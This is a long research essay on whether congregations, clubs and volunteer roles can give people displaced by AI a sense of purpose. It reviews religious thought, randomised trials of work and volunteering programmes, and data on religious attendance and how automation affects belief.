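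Pope Leo XIV has made AI and labour a theme of his papacy. In May 2025 he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on AI, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of industrial workers. He writes that AI systems "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean", as quoted in News Times' *Main takeaways from Pope Leo's encyclical on AI* (2026). If work is something a person knows from within, a machine could carry out all of a nurse's tasks without doing her work.

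Word on Fire's *When Machines Take the Work, What Happens to the Soul* (2025) shows a tension in the Catholic position. The essay states that dignity comes from God and not from output, but also that dignity becomes "fragile" without the discipline of work. The two claims are compatible if jobless people keep their full worth but get less practice in patience and cooperation. The essay proposes that parishes help people contribute through service, crafts, caregiving and teaching.

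The Sabbath limits work. The Bible commands six days of labour and a day of rest, which also applies to servants, foreigners and animals. Traditional Jewish law forbids 39 kinds of activity on that day, paid or unpaid, including cooking, writing and lighting a fire. A person without a job therefore still has something to stop doing, and the day still differs from the rest of the week. Abraham Joshua Heschel, a rabbi and philosopher, wrote that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath. Even so, a day of rest probably means less to someone who has had no obligations on the other six.

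The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper defended a life that does not revolve around work. Whitmer, in *Cult*, explains that Pieper used "leisure" to mean a calm, receptive state in which a person can see the world as a whole and affirm it, rather than free time. On this view, a holiday that refreshes people for more work is still part of work. Pieper believed that leisure grows out of worship and turns into laziness without it, so he would not have expected displaced workers to find leisure just because their jobs had disappeared.

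These thinkers would judge the nurse's new life differently. Perkins would approve of her visits but object if she gave them up to enjoy her income. John Paul II would say she never stopped working. Pieper would care more about whether she could sit through Mass, or beside a dying man, without needing to achieve anything. None of them thought a good life requires a wage, but they disagree about whether it requires being useful. A congregation's answer to that question would affect how it treats members who are too ill or too tired to volunteer.

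### Joining for the benefits

People cannot get some things by trying to get them. Elster's *States that are essentially by-products* describes mental and social states that arise only from things people do for other reasons. The chapter of the same name in his book *Sour Grapes* gives the example of spontaneity, which people lose as soon as they try to be spontaneous. Pieper made the same point about worship. He observed that someone who prays before bed may sleep better, but nobody would think of prayer as a way of getting to sleep.

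If a sense of purpose comes only as a by-product of pursuing something else, a man who joins a congregation to find purpose will keep checking whether he has found it, and the checking will get in the way. Jobs avoid this problem because people go to work for the wage. A nurse, for example, works to earn a living and treat her patients, and a sense of purpose comes with it. A club that existed only to give its members purpose would not avoid the problem, because they would have no other reason to attend.

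The objection applies to only some of what congregations and clubs provide. A man who joins a choir to meet people will meet people, and Tuesday rehearsals will give his week a fixed point whatever his motives. Religious comfort, a sense of purpose and the feeling of being needed are harder to seek directly. This limitation is serious because purpose seems to matter more for mental health than company does.

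*What Will We Do?* extends the worry to whole societies, arguing that "when meaning becomes a target, it ceases to be meaning". It predicts that if governments declared volunteering or care to be the new purpose of life, people would do it without finding it meaningful. The essay cites the Soviet worker and the Protestant calling as precedents, but the calling is a poor example. Van Hoorn and Maseland found that unemployment hurts people more in historically Protestant societies, which suggests that people there took the duty to work seriously.

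Religious traditions can reply to Elster that practice often comes before belief. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe but couldn't that they should start by acting as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said. He expected belief to follow from habit. Something similar can happen without any faith. Suppose the nurse agrees to visit because she is lonely. Within a few weeks an old man is expecting her every Thursday, and she goes because he is waiting. She still wants company, but that is no longer why she goes. Elster's argument shows that she could not have produced a sense of purpose by concentrating on it, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to start visiting for selfish reasons.

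It is unclear how often this happens, because studies have had mixed results on whether people who became more religious benefited. To test the objection, researchers would need to find out why people joined, then check whether those who came for company or comfort gained less than those who came for the worship itself.

Congregations and clubs would probably do better to ask newcomers for help than to promise them meaning. A newcomer who is asked to drive someone to church on Sunday has something to think about other than their own well-being.

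### Will anyone still need them?

A congregation can give members a sense of purpose by asking for their help, but only if it really needs that help, and a self-driving car could replace a member who drives someone to church. People may need a member because nobody else will do a task, or because they want a person, perhaps a particular one, to do it. Automation threatens the first kind of need much more than the second.

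Many workers care a great deal about feeling useful. Collier draws on the anthropologist Claudia Strauss, who collected accounts from people out of work during the Covid-19 lockdowns. A Las Vegas bartender did not want "free money for no work" and said, "We want to feel useful." The experience of Ostrander's volunteers suggests that people may carry on even when they doubt that they are useful. They mostly enjoyed volunteering, though some admitted that much of it was busywork. They also had wealth and social position to fall back on, which most displaced workers would not have.

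Congregations and clubs offer roles of both kinds, as these examples show:

| Role | What others need from it | Would a capable machine do? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer firefighter | Someone to put out the fire | Yes |
| Club treasurer | Accurate accounts | Mostly, though members may want a person to answer for them |
| Driver for housebound members | A lift, and often a chat | For the lift |
| Parish visitor | Company | It depends on the person visited |
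| Choir singer | Someone to sing with | No |
| Sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous | Someone who has stopped drinking | No |
| Tenth person at Jewish communal prayer | Their presence | No |

A congregation can need someone simply to be present. Jewish law requires ten adults for certain prayers, and Orthodox communities count only men. The tenth person needs no special skill, but the other nine can't say those prayers until that person arrives. Choirs are also encouraging, because amateurs still meet to sing after about a century of being able to listen to recordings of far better singers. They want to take part.

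The parish visitor is the most uncertain case. If Leo XIV is right that a machine can imitate friendship but cannot be a friend, it could not give a lonely man what the nurse gives him. But the man may disagree. *What Will We Do?* notes that people have sometimes rated chatbots' responses as more empathetic than those of humans. This doesn't show that people want a machine at their bedside, but some housebound people may prefer a companion that is available at any hour and never gets bored. Others may want a human visitor enough to pay for one. The economist Alex Imas, whom Collier cites, expects jobs to survive in a "relational sector" where customers value having a person do the work. Visiting could then become a paid occupation, which might give the nurse a career again.

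If a town kept its volunteer fire company after robots had become better at fighting fires, the volunteers would still train together and have their uniforms. But they would know that the town was humouring them, and perhaps that houses were burning for longer as a result. Roles that depend on a person's presence avoid this problem, but many of them require little skill. Some Jewish prayers require ten people, so the tenth person is indispensable for an hour, but nobody admires them for being good at it. Someone who misses being good at a difficult job and recognised for it would be better off in a choir with demanding standards.

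## Which programmes have given people without jobs a valued role?

The best experimental evidence that a new role helps people without jobs comes from two programmes that paid them to work, one in a refugee camp and the other in the municipality that contains Marienthal. Trials of volunteering also show gains, but less consistently and mostly in older people. Hardly anyone has properly tested the roles that congregations and clubs could offer displaced workers.

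### The same money with and without work

Jahoda and Fryer disagreed about whether unemployed people suffer more from losing the work itself or from losing the pay. Researchers can separate the two by giving some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally take formal jobs.

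Researchers randomly assigned each of 149 blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group earned an average of 450 taka a week, about $5.30. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for the same survey. An extra 450 taka was enough to at least double what a person could consume in a week.

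Three days a week, workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that aid organisations needed the information to improve their services, and staff checked the sheets for mistakes.

Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, sense of control and feelings of stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. The severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group, compared with 0.15 in a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the same camps. Life satisfaction, however, rose significantly with cash alone as well as with work.

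Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, so a wish to please the interviewers is unlikely to explain all the gains. Six weeks after the job ended, they still reported less stress and greater well-being than the control group.

Companionship does not seem to have been the reason. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, and the extra conversations took place on their days off. A calendar showing their working days in advance made no difference either. The clearest change was in how people saw their place in the family. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than cash recipients did, and almost all of the difference came from men. Men who received cash without work ranked themselves slightly lower than before, while women ranked themselves higher with either work or cash alone.

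These results are only partly encouraging for congregations. They support the idea that a role can give people something money can't, but a man's standing in his family may have risen because he was bringing home wages, and a parish visitor is unpaid. Hussam and colleagues also found little sign that the job's usefulness to the community mattered.

To test whether people would work unpaid, the researchers offered an extra week at various wages after the eight weeks ended, and about 70% of workers were willing to do it for nothing. More than half turned down 200 taka for an easy survey, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, in order to work unpaid. But one unpaid week after eight paid ones is very different from years of unpaid service, and some workers may have hoped for another job, although the researchers had told them there would be none.

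The refugees were also unusually idle (only 11% had worked in the previous month), and many had lost relatives to violence. A few hours of work probably matter more in a camp than in a town where people have other things to do.

### A job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The state paid for these jobs, whereas in the 1930s nothing had replaced the jobs lost when the local mill closed. People who turned down an offer kept their benefits, but nobody who received one after the eight weeks of preparatory training refused it.

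Most participants worked for a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Others took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Staff adapted the tasks and hours to people's health and other commitments, and everyone earned at least the minimum wage in the relevant collective agreement. Over three and a half years, 112 people qualified and 80 of them found a job, 13 without a subsidy.

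In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) sorted the 62 people who qualified at the outset into 31 pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. They compared the two groups in February 2021, when the early group had been able to work for about two months and the later group was just starting its training.

Average income was €1,280 a month in the early group and €888 in the later one. The table shows both groups' scores on Jahoda's six benefits, on scales from 0 to 1, with 95% margins of error for the differences.

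| Benefit | Later group | Early group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | +0.20 ± 0.14 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | +0.14 ± 0.16 |
| Regular activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | +0.11 ± 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.09 ± 0.13 |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.06 ± 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | +0.05 ± 0.12 |

The score for every benefit improved, and the overall score rose by 0.11 ± 0.08. But only 43 people answered these questions, too few to be sure about most of the individual benefits. Kasy and Lehner count recognition as a clear gain because they tested only for improvement, while the margin in the table allows for change in either direction. A separate measure of social inclusion rose from 0.52 to 0.76, but its margin of 0.39 is too wide to conclude much from the rise.

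These figures understate the effect of a job on those who got one, because being in the early group raised the share of time people spent employed by only about 50 percentage points. If the benefits all came from having a job, that effect would be roughly twice as large.

Time structure changed least, which is surprising because a job organises the day. One likely reason is that the later group had just begun training, which also gave them a timetable. The survey also took place during the pandemic, when many people's routines had changed.

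The earlier and later groups scored almost the same on a separate measure of social status. The programme may still have raised status, because people in the later group, before starting a job, already scored 0.12 ± 0.10 higher than similar unemployed people in three other towns. Expecting a job, or simply being part of the programme, may have improved how they saw their own standing. Publicity could also hurt, because some participants disliked the press attention to their unemployment.

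A year later, when both groups had been able to work for at least ten months, participants' combined score for Jahoda's benefits was still 0.13 ± 0.06 higher than that of unemployed people in the other towns. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one because only 30% of the people approached in those towns answered the survey, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl.

Public spending was €1,092 a month for each participant, 28% more than the €850 for each long-term unemployed person in the other towns. Both figures include unemployment benefits. About 30% of the programme's costs returned to the state in taxes and social insurance contributions. Oxford Martin School's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2025), a policy brief on the pilot, forecasts a cost slightly below that of unemployment benefits. The higher figure is more convincing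 because Kasy and Lehner used records of actual spending up to the end of the programme.

The guarantee did little to move people into ordinary jobs. Over the three and a half years, participants spent 198 days in unsubsidised employment, compared with 169 days for unemployed people in the other towns. A larger Austrian programme for people aged 50 and over did much better. According to *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026), up to two years of fully subsidised work raised regular employment by 43 percentage points two years after the programme ended, though it had no measurable effect on health in the short run. The rise in employment depends on employers having jobs to fill. Where automation has removed those jobs, the subsidised role itself would have to be worth having for years.

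Austria is extending the idea to older workers. Vienna.at reports that the government planned to support jobs in non-profit projects for people over 55 in 2026 and 2027. Such jobs can disappear if government policy changes. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed state-provided work in the Gulf, warn that such work can sustain well-being but leave people dependent on whoever provides it.

### What happens when researchers assign people to volunteer

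Volunteering costs much less than a guaranteed job, and it looks very good for health in studies that simply compare volunteers with other people. Jenkinson, Dickens and colleagues (2013), in *Is volunteering a public health intervention?*, pooled five such studies and found that volunteers were 22% less likely to die over four to seven years. Volunteers also tended to be less depressed and more satisfied with their lives.

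The experiments that Jenkinson and colleagues reviewed did not confirm this. Three randomised trials found no effect on depression. Two controlled trials, one of them randomised, found no significant change in purpose in life. The experiments also showed no clear effect on loneliness or feeling useful, although single trials found less stress and greater well-being.

The five randomised trials were too small to be conclusive, with 308 participants between them, or about 60 each. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, far larger than anyone should expect from a few hours of volunteering. *Voluntary work for the physical and mental health of older volunteers*, a later review, combined three studies and found a benefit for depression of only 0.12 standard deviations, with a range from zero to 0.23. Most other reviews report that volunteers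 are less depressed, but *Exploring the Effects of Volunteering on the Social, Mental, and Physical Health* suggests that Jenkinson and colleagues may have found more mixed results because they included better studies.

The largest trial of regular volunteering tested Experience Corps in Baltimore, where volunteers helped primary-school children with reading, maths and behaviour. *A Social Model for Health Promotion for an Aging Population* describes an earlier pilot with 128 volunteers aged 60 to 86. After four to eight months, those placed in schools were more active and stronger than the control group, and had more people they could turn to for help.

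The full trial randomly assigned 702 people to a control group or to the programme, which asked for 15 hours a week over two school years. The volunteers came to feel that they were doing more for younger generations, according to the USC Leonard Davis School of Gerontology. This is close to Jahoda's collective purpose. *The Impact of Meaningful Volunteer Engagement in Aging Adults* (Carlson and Rebok, 2019) also reports benefits for the mind and brain that were greater for people who volunteered more. That pattern is weaker evidence than a comparison between the randomly assigned groups, because healthier people can manage more hours.

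Volunteering in a useful place did not guarantee a useful role. *Program Practices Predict Intergenerational Interaction Among Children and Adults* notes that some Experience Corps volunteers felt their talents were underused. An engineer displaced by automation might feel the same after a morning of sharpening pencils in a classroom.

A trial in Hong Kong tested a programme closer to what a congregation might organise. It recruited 375 lonely people aged 50 to 70 who had no job and had done little recent volunteering. About half learned to support isolated older people by telephone and agreed to do so for two hours a week for six months. The rest attended classes on health and well-being. *The effects of volunteering on loneliness among lonely older adults* (2025) reports that volunteering reduced loneliness by 0.41 standard deviations on one scale and 0.70 on another, compared with the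 classes. *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Jiang, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that life satisfaction also rose.

*Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults* reports that the comparison group also had social gatherings, so the volunteers' gains probably came from more than having company. Pay cannot explain the gains either, because volunteers received only $25, on completing their training. The volunteers also had someone expecting their calls, much as the old man in the earlier example expects the nurse on Thursdays.

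Most of the gain had disappeared by twelve months. People who still volunteered for more than two hours a week remained less lonely, but those who felt better may have been more likely to continue. The trial also ran during the pandemic, when a regular phone call probably helped more than usual.

Another pandemic scheme suggests that even occasional help can benefit the helper. *Happy to help* studied England's NHS Volunteer Responders, a programme that had more volunteers than tasks and assigned the tasks at random. Among more than 9,000 volunteers, it found that helping raised life satisfaction and the feeling of belonging to a local community. It estimated the benefits at no less than 140 times the costs, but that ratio depends heavily on the money value given to feeling better. Many of the volunteers also had jobs, and all had signed up to help, so those given nothing to do may have been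 disappointed.

### Christian teaching and church job clubs

The best experiment on a religious programme tested teaching and did not give participants a role. For *Randomizing Religion* (2021), Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan worked with a Protestant charity in the Philippines that ran weekly classes for very poor households on Christian values, health and earning a living over about four months. The researchers randomly assigned 6,276 households to receive the full programme, only the Christian part, only the practical parts, or nothing. They could then isolate the effect of the Christian part by comparing households that received it with those that did not.

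Six months after the classes ended, the Christian teaching had made people more religious and raised household income by about 9%. It had not made them significantly more satisfied with their lives, and they ranked themselves lower economically than the comparison households did. Two years later, they were no more religious than the comparison households, although more of them identified as Protestant.

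The experiment is the strongest evidence here on church outreach to people who had not sought it, and its result for life satisfaction is disappointing. But most of the participants already had jobs, and attending a class did not make anyone depend on them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a jobless person would fare if a congregation asked them to run its food bank.

Church job clubs serve unemployed people, who usually meet every week to practise interviews, share news of vacancies and encourage each other, often with some prayer. In a study for the US Department of Labor, John Trutko and colleagues (2014) visited clubs run by religious and community groups. Volunteers ran many of them on tiny budgets, and few clubs kept good records of what happened to members afterwards. Such records can't show whether members found work sooner than they would have without the clubs.

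Researchers have tested secular versions more thoroughly. In 1975 the psychologist Nathan Azrin and colleagues reported that 92% of job club members found work within three months, compared with 60% of similar jobseekers outside the club. In the JOBS II trial of 1,801 Americans who had recently lost their jobs, a week of workshops improved mental health and employment mainly among people at high risk of depression. A church could probably copy much of these programmes cheaply.

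However, a job club would be less useful if work became scarce. It gives people company and something to do on the understanding that they will soon find a job and leave. If members had little chance of finding one, the weekly meeting might sustain their hope of working again, which Hetschko and colleagues think makes unemployed people unhappy. The club would then need a purpose other than finding work.

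### Men's Sheds and social prescribing

Men's Sheds have given a valued role to people without jobs, mainly retired men. The sheds, which began in Australia in the 1990s, are shared workshops where members repair furniture, make toys or build benches for local groups. Members talk while they work, which may suit men who would never join a support group. In theory, a shed gives them several of the benefits Jahoda attributed to employment.

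Men's Sheds are a promising idea, but the research on them is weak. Reviews by Nathan Wilson and Reinie Cordier (2013) and by Christine Milligan and colleagues (2016) found mostly interviews and small surveys of men who already belonged. Members often say that the shed gave them friends and a reason to leave the house. But such studies largely miss men who disliked the shed and stopped going, and without a comparison group they cannot show how members would have fared otherwise.

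Social prescribing could bring more people to sheds, choirs and congregations. A doctor refers a patient to a link worker, who discusses what might help and puts the patient in touch with a local group. Liz Bickerdike and colleagues (2017) reviewed 15 evaluations of British schemes and judged all 15 evaluations to be at high risk of bias. Many had no comparison group, so patients who would have recovered anyway could make a scheme look effective.

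Better studies have been less encouraging. Bridget Kiely and colleagues (2022) reviewed eight controlled studies of link workers, five of them randomised. The four that measured health-related quality of life found no effect, and neither did three of the four that measured mental health. The review found no analysis of whether the schemes were worth their cost. These studies tested referral by a link worker, so they don't show that the groups themselves are ineffective. Many patients may never have joined a group, and those who did may have taken no active part.

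### Benefits that took a lifetime to appear

Most of these studies ended within two years, which could make a programme look better or worse than it is. The Civilian Conservation Corps shows how much a short study can miss. Between 1933 and 1942, this American programme employed young men from poor families to plant trees, build trails and fight fires. They lived in camps and earned $30 a month, most of which went to their families. The government spent about $1,000 a year per man, in the money of the time.

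In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (2024), Anna Aizer and colleagues matched enrolment records from Colorado and New Mexico to census, army, pension and death records. Men who served longer grew taller, earned more over their lifetimes and lived longer, by about a year for each additional year of service. Longer service did not improve their employment or wages in the short run, so an evaluator in 1940 would probably have called the programme a failure.

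How long the men stayed was not random. Some may have left early because they were ill or homesick, or because they had found a job. Aizer and colleagues compared men from the same camps and accounted for their backgrounds, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the results but doesn't rule it out.

It is also hard to attribute the gains to having a valued role, because the men got regular meals, medical care and exercise at an age when many were still growing, and some had gone hungry at home. A well-fed 45-year-old accountant who planted trees would not gain a year of life for those reasons. The study is stronger evidence against judging a programme after a few months than for using camps to help displaced workers today.

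### Pay, obligation, usefulness and company

The programmes differ in what they gave people and what they asked in return. The table shows how each one was set up and the best evidence for its effects.

| Programme | Pay | Obligation | Visible usefulness | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee survey work | Wage | Set days, checked work | Some | Little | Randomised; clear gain over cash |
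| Gramatneusiedl jobs | Wage | Employment contract | High | Colleagues | Small randomised trial; overall gain |
| Experience Corps | Small stipend | 15 hours a week | High | Pupils, staff, volunteers | Randomised; stronger sense of helping the young |
| Hong Kong telephone support | $25 in total | 2 hours a week | High | Mostly by phone | Randomised; less loneliness, mostly faded |
| Philippine Christian classes | None | Weekly class | Little | Classmates | Randomised; higher income, not satisfaction |
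| Church job clubs | None | Weak | Some, through mutual help | Other jobseekers | Few records of outcomes |
| Men's Sheds | None | Weak | Often high | Other members | Mostly interviews and small surveys |
| Social prescribing | None | Weak | Depends on the group | Depends on the group | Controlled studies; little effect |
| Civilian Conservation Corps | Wage, mostly sent home | Life in a camp | High | Constant | Not randomised; lifetime gains |

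In the programmes with the clearest psychological gains, people had a definite task and someone who expected them to do it. The refugees had to hand in their sheets, and the Hong Kong volunteers had to make their calls. A patient whose link worker suggests a choir has somewhere to go, but the choir has no particular need for them. But obligation and usefulness nearly always came together, so we can't tell from these programmes which matters more.

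Social contact seems to matter less than its popularity as a remedy suggests. The refugees benefited from work that brought them little extra conversation, and the Hong Kong volunteers did better than people who had their own gatherings. Social contact also played a small role in Paul and colleagues' data.

Pay is the hardest of the four to judge. The refugee trial shows that work with pay can do more than the same pay without work, and the OpenResearch trial found that Americans given a guaranteed income spent most of the time it freed up on leisure. The Hong Kong trial shows that a role with almost no pay can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. But none of these trials gave people the same task with and without a wage. For the men in the camps, the wage may have made the role respectable at home.

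The effect sizes can't be used to rank the programmes, because the trials measured different outcomes against different control groups. The refugee trial measured a mixture of mood, health and self-worth, and its control group had almost nothing to do. The Hong Kong trial measured loneliness and compared volunteers with people who took classes. Gains of 0.70 from volunteering and 0.21 from employment therefore don't mean that volunteering helps three times as much as a job. The costs are also hard to compare. The refugee figure, about $42 per person over eight weeks, covers wages but not staff, while the Austrian figure covers benefits, wages and supervision.

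No trial here compares a role in a congregation with the same role in a secular group, so it is unknown whether shared worship adds any value. No one has tested lasting unpaid roles among displaced workers in their thirties and forties who have a secure income, either. Researchers could address both gaps in one trial by guaranteeing everyone the same income, then randomly offering some people a place as visitors with a parish, others the same visiting work with a secular charity, and the rest no role. They would need to follow people for several years, because the Hong Kong volunteers lost most of their gains within a year.

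## Do congregations and associations have the members, money and reach to help?

American congregations and clubs have room for many displaced workers, but they couldn't support them financially and would struggle to find each of them useful work. Attendance and volunteering have recovered from the pandemic but remain below the levels of earlier decades. People without degrees are also the least involved in religious and civic life. Congregations depend largely on donations from members' wages, so mass job loss would cut their income just as more people needed help.

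### Attendance after the long decline

Surveys differ on how many Americans attend religious services, partly because people report attending more often when they speak to an interviewer by phone than when they answer on paper or online. The table compares figures from Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels*, a survey of 40,000 adults by the research institute PRRI (2026), and the Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*.

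| Survey | Attend weekly | Seldom or never attend | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 31% (includes "nearly weekly") | 57% | 24% |
| PRRI, 2025 | 26% | 53% | 28% |
| Pew, 2023–24 | 25% | 49% | about 30% (2026) |

These figures follow a long decline. *Attendance at Religious Services* (Abbamonte, 2026) reports that the share of Americans attending religious services weekly fell from 35% in 1975 to 25% in 2024. Formal membership fell faster. Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* cites Gallup's finding that 70% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999 and 47% in 2020. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 37% said they were members, though some of that last drop may come from the change of pollster and method.

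The decline has paused since 2020. Brumley (2026) reports in *Religious observance in US 'stable,' combined research says* that about 70% of adults still identify with a religion and 47% pray daily. In 2026, 34% had attended a service in person in the past month, and another 11% had only watched one online or on television.

Volunteering fell by seven percentage points during the pandemic, the largest fall that AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service, has recorded. It had recovered about five of those points by the year to September 2023, when 75.7 million Americans, or 28%, volunteered through an organisation. The Census Bureau released a survey for 2025 on 1 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026), so these figures may be out of date.

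In England, the share of adults volunteering through a group at least once a month fell from 27% in 2013–14 to 16% ten years later, according to the government's Community Life Survey. In Nigeria, close to nine in ten people told Pew in surveys published in 2018 that they attended services every week. A congregation in Lagos can reach nearly everyone in its neighbourhood, while an English parish church has contact with only a small minority.

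### Claims of a revival

FactCheck.org's *No Clear Evidence Religion Is 'Bigger and Stronger' in U.S.* (2026) found little support in several surveys for President Trump's June 2026 claim that religion in America was "bigger and stronger" than it had been in many years. The political scientist Ryan Burge, whose data show a small fall in the share of nonreligious Americans in 2025, calls the situation "a plateau, not a reversal".

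The best evidence for a revival concerns young men. Gallup found that 42% of men aged 18 to 29 called religion very important to them in 2024–25, up from 28% two years earlier, and that 40% attended services at least monthly, up seven percentage points. Much of the growth in attendance was among young Republicans. PRRI found no such change. It reported that 20% of young men attended weekly in both 2024 and 2025, and that the gap between the sexes closed because young women had become less religious.

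Pew's figures help reconcile these results. Among Americans born between 2004 and 2008, 41% attend religious services at least monthly, compared with 27% of those born between 2000 and 2003 and 33% of all adults, according to Religion Unplugged's *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults* (2026). A survey with more 19-year-olds than 25-year-olds could therefore appear to show a revival. Earlier groups of very young adults sometimes also started out fairly observant, then became less so. Cooperman (2026) and two Pew colleagues found no clear evidence that any generation they could follow over time had become more religious.

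Estimates of churchgoing in Britain vary with how a survey recruits its respondents. The Bible Society's *The Quiet Revival* (2025) reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rose from 8% to 12% of adults between 2018 and 2024, with the sharpest rise among the young. It relied on an online panel that people choose to join. The British Social Attitudes survey, which picks households at random, found a fall from about 12% to 9% over the same years. *The Quiet Revival* has since been withdrawn, and by March 2026 even Justin Brierley, who wrote a book on the rebirth of belief in God, was calling the withdrawal embarrassing, according to Religion Watch's *Current Research*. Brierley still sees signs of interest, including more than 20,000 adult baptisms expected in France at Easter 2026. Adult baptisms can rise while total attendance falls, because far more people quietly stop attending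 than are baptised.

### The people whom groups reach least

Americans with degrees are much more likely to take part in civic and religious organizations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 survey, 38.8% of college graduates aged 25 and over had volunteered in the past year, compared with 15.6% of people who had only finished high school and 8.1% of those who had not. The Pew Research Center's *Americans with higher education and income are more likely to be involved* (2019) shows that 57% of adults took part in at least one community group in 2017, and that people with more education and income were more likely to do so. White Americans with more education are also more likely to attend church, a gap that Wilcox and colleagues traced back to the 1970s.

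Less educated Americans also have fewer close friends than they used to. The share of those with a high school education or less who had at least six close friends fell from 49% in 1990 to 17% in 2024, according to the Survey Center on American Life's *Disconnected* (2024). The same study found that college graduates have better access to community spaces, and that more than a fifth of Americans have access to none of the ten most common kinds. Black Americans without degrees were the most disconnected group, according to a passage quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *Class divide plagues American civic life*.

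The friendship figures matter because people usually join a group when somebody asks them. A laid-off warehouse worker with two friends is less likely to know anyone in a choir than a laid-off accountant with ten.

However, AI may not follow the pattern of earlier automation. Newer estimates by O'Neill and colleagues include teachers, therapists and senior executives among the workers exposed to AI. If such people lost their jobs first, more of the people out of work would already belong to a congregation or club, and some would know how to run one. They would also be among its more generous donors.

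### Does automation itself make people less religious?

Congregations might shrink for a reason that has nothing to do with job loss. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people turn to God partly for practical help, such as healing the sick or bringing rain, and need this less when machines solve the same problems. Other technologies also solve problems, but Jackson and colleagues think AI is different because people see it as going beyond ordinary human limits. They tested the idea in five ways:

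| People studied | Exposure to automation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–19 | Number of industrial robots | Importance of religion fell about 3% a decade where robots were common |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–16 | Growth in robots, 2010–15 | A fall of similar size where robots spread fastest |
| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–20 | Importance of programming in their job | Odds of believing in God 45% lower in more exposed jobs |
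| 238 workers at an Indonesian food company, over three weeks | How often they had used AI that week | Correlation of −0.24 with religiosity a week later |
| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about AI instead of science | Religious conviction 0.71 points lower on a 7-point scale |

In the first two studies, "common" and "fastest" mean one standard deviation above average. Places one standard deviation below average showed no clear change in either study. The comparison between countries accounted for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity, so general development is not an obvious explanation. Attitudes to issues such as divorce and abortion strongly predicted how religious a country was, but not how fast religion declined there.

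In the American study, some of the apparent effect of robots on faith might be an effect of job loss, because robots can put people out of work and losing a job can keep people at home. Jackson and colleagues accounted for each area's unemployment rate when they compared levels of religiosity. But they could not test whether religion declined faster in areas with more unemployment, because that version of their statistical model failed to produce an answer.

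The New Zealand figure sounds larger than it is because it compares odds, the number of believers divided by the number of non-believers. If half the people in jobs with average exposure believed in God, their odds would be 1. Odds 45% lower would be 0.55, so the share of believers would be 0.55 ÷ 1.55, or about 35%, which is 15 percentage points lower. Most of that difference probably reflects who becomes a programmer. When the researchers separated differences between people from changes within the same person, the within-person effect was only about a quarter as large as the between-person one, though it did not vanish. Exposure two survey rounds earlier also predicted disbelief, which suggests that any effect may build up slowly. Programming is also a rough measure of exposure, since a web developer in 2012 worked with computers all day but not necessarily with AI.

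The Indonesian study measured AI use directly, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for how religious each worker was a week earlier. But managers did not assign AI to workers at random, and three weeks is a very short time to observe a change in faith.

Only the experiment can show cause and effect, and its design exaggerates the result. Participants read three short texts. The AI group's included texts on ChatGPT and internet-connected farming, while the science group's covered a brain region involved in sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. Participants then rated whether each text strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Reading about photosynthesis may well make a believer feel closer to God. Nobody read a neutral text, so the gap of 0.71 points could as easily mean that the science texts raised people's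 faith as that the AI texts lowered it. The gap was 1.05 points among religious participants and small enough to be due to chance among others.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other possible mechanisms. Jobs that involve AI may lead people to ask how things work more than why they exist. Norris and Inglehart's older theory holds that people become less religious as their lives become more secure, whichever technology brings the security. On that theory, mass unemployment could make people more religious by making their lives less secure.

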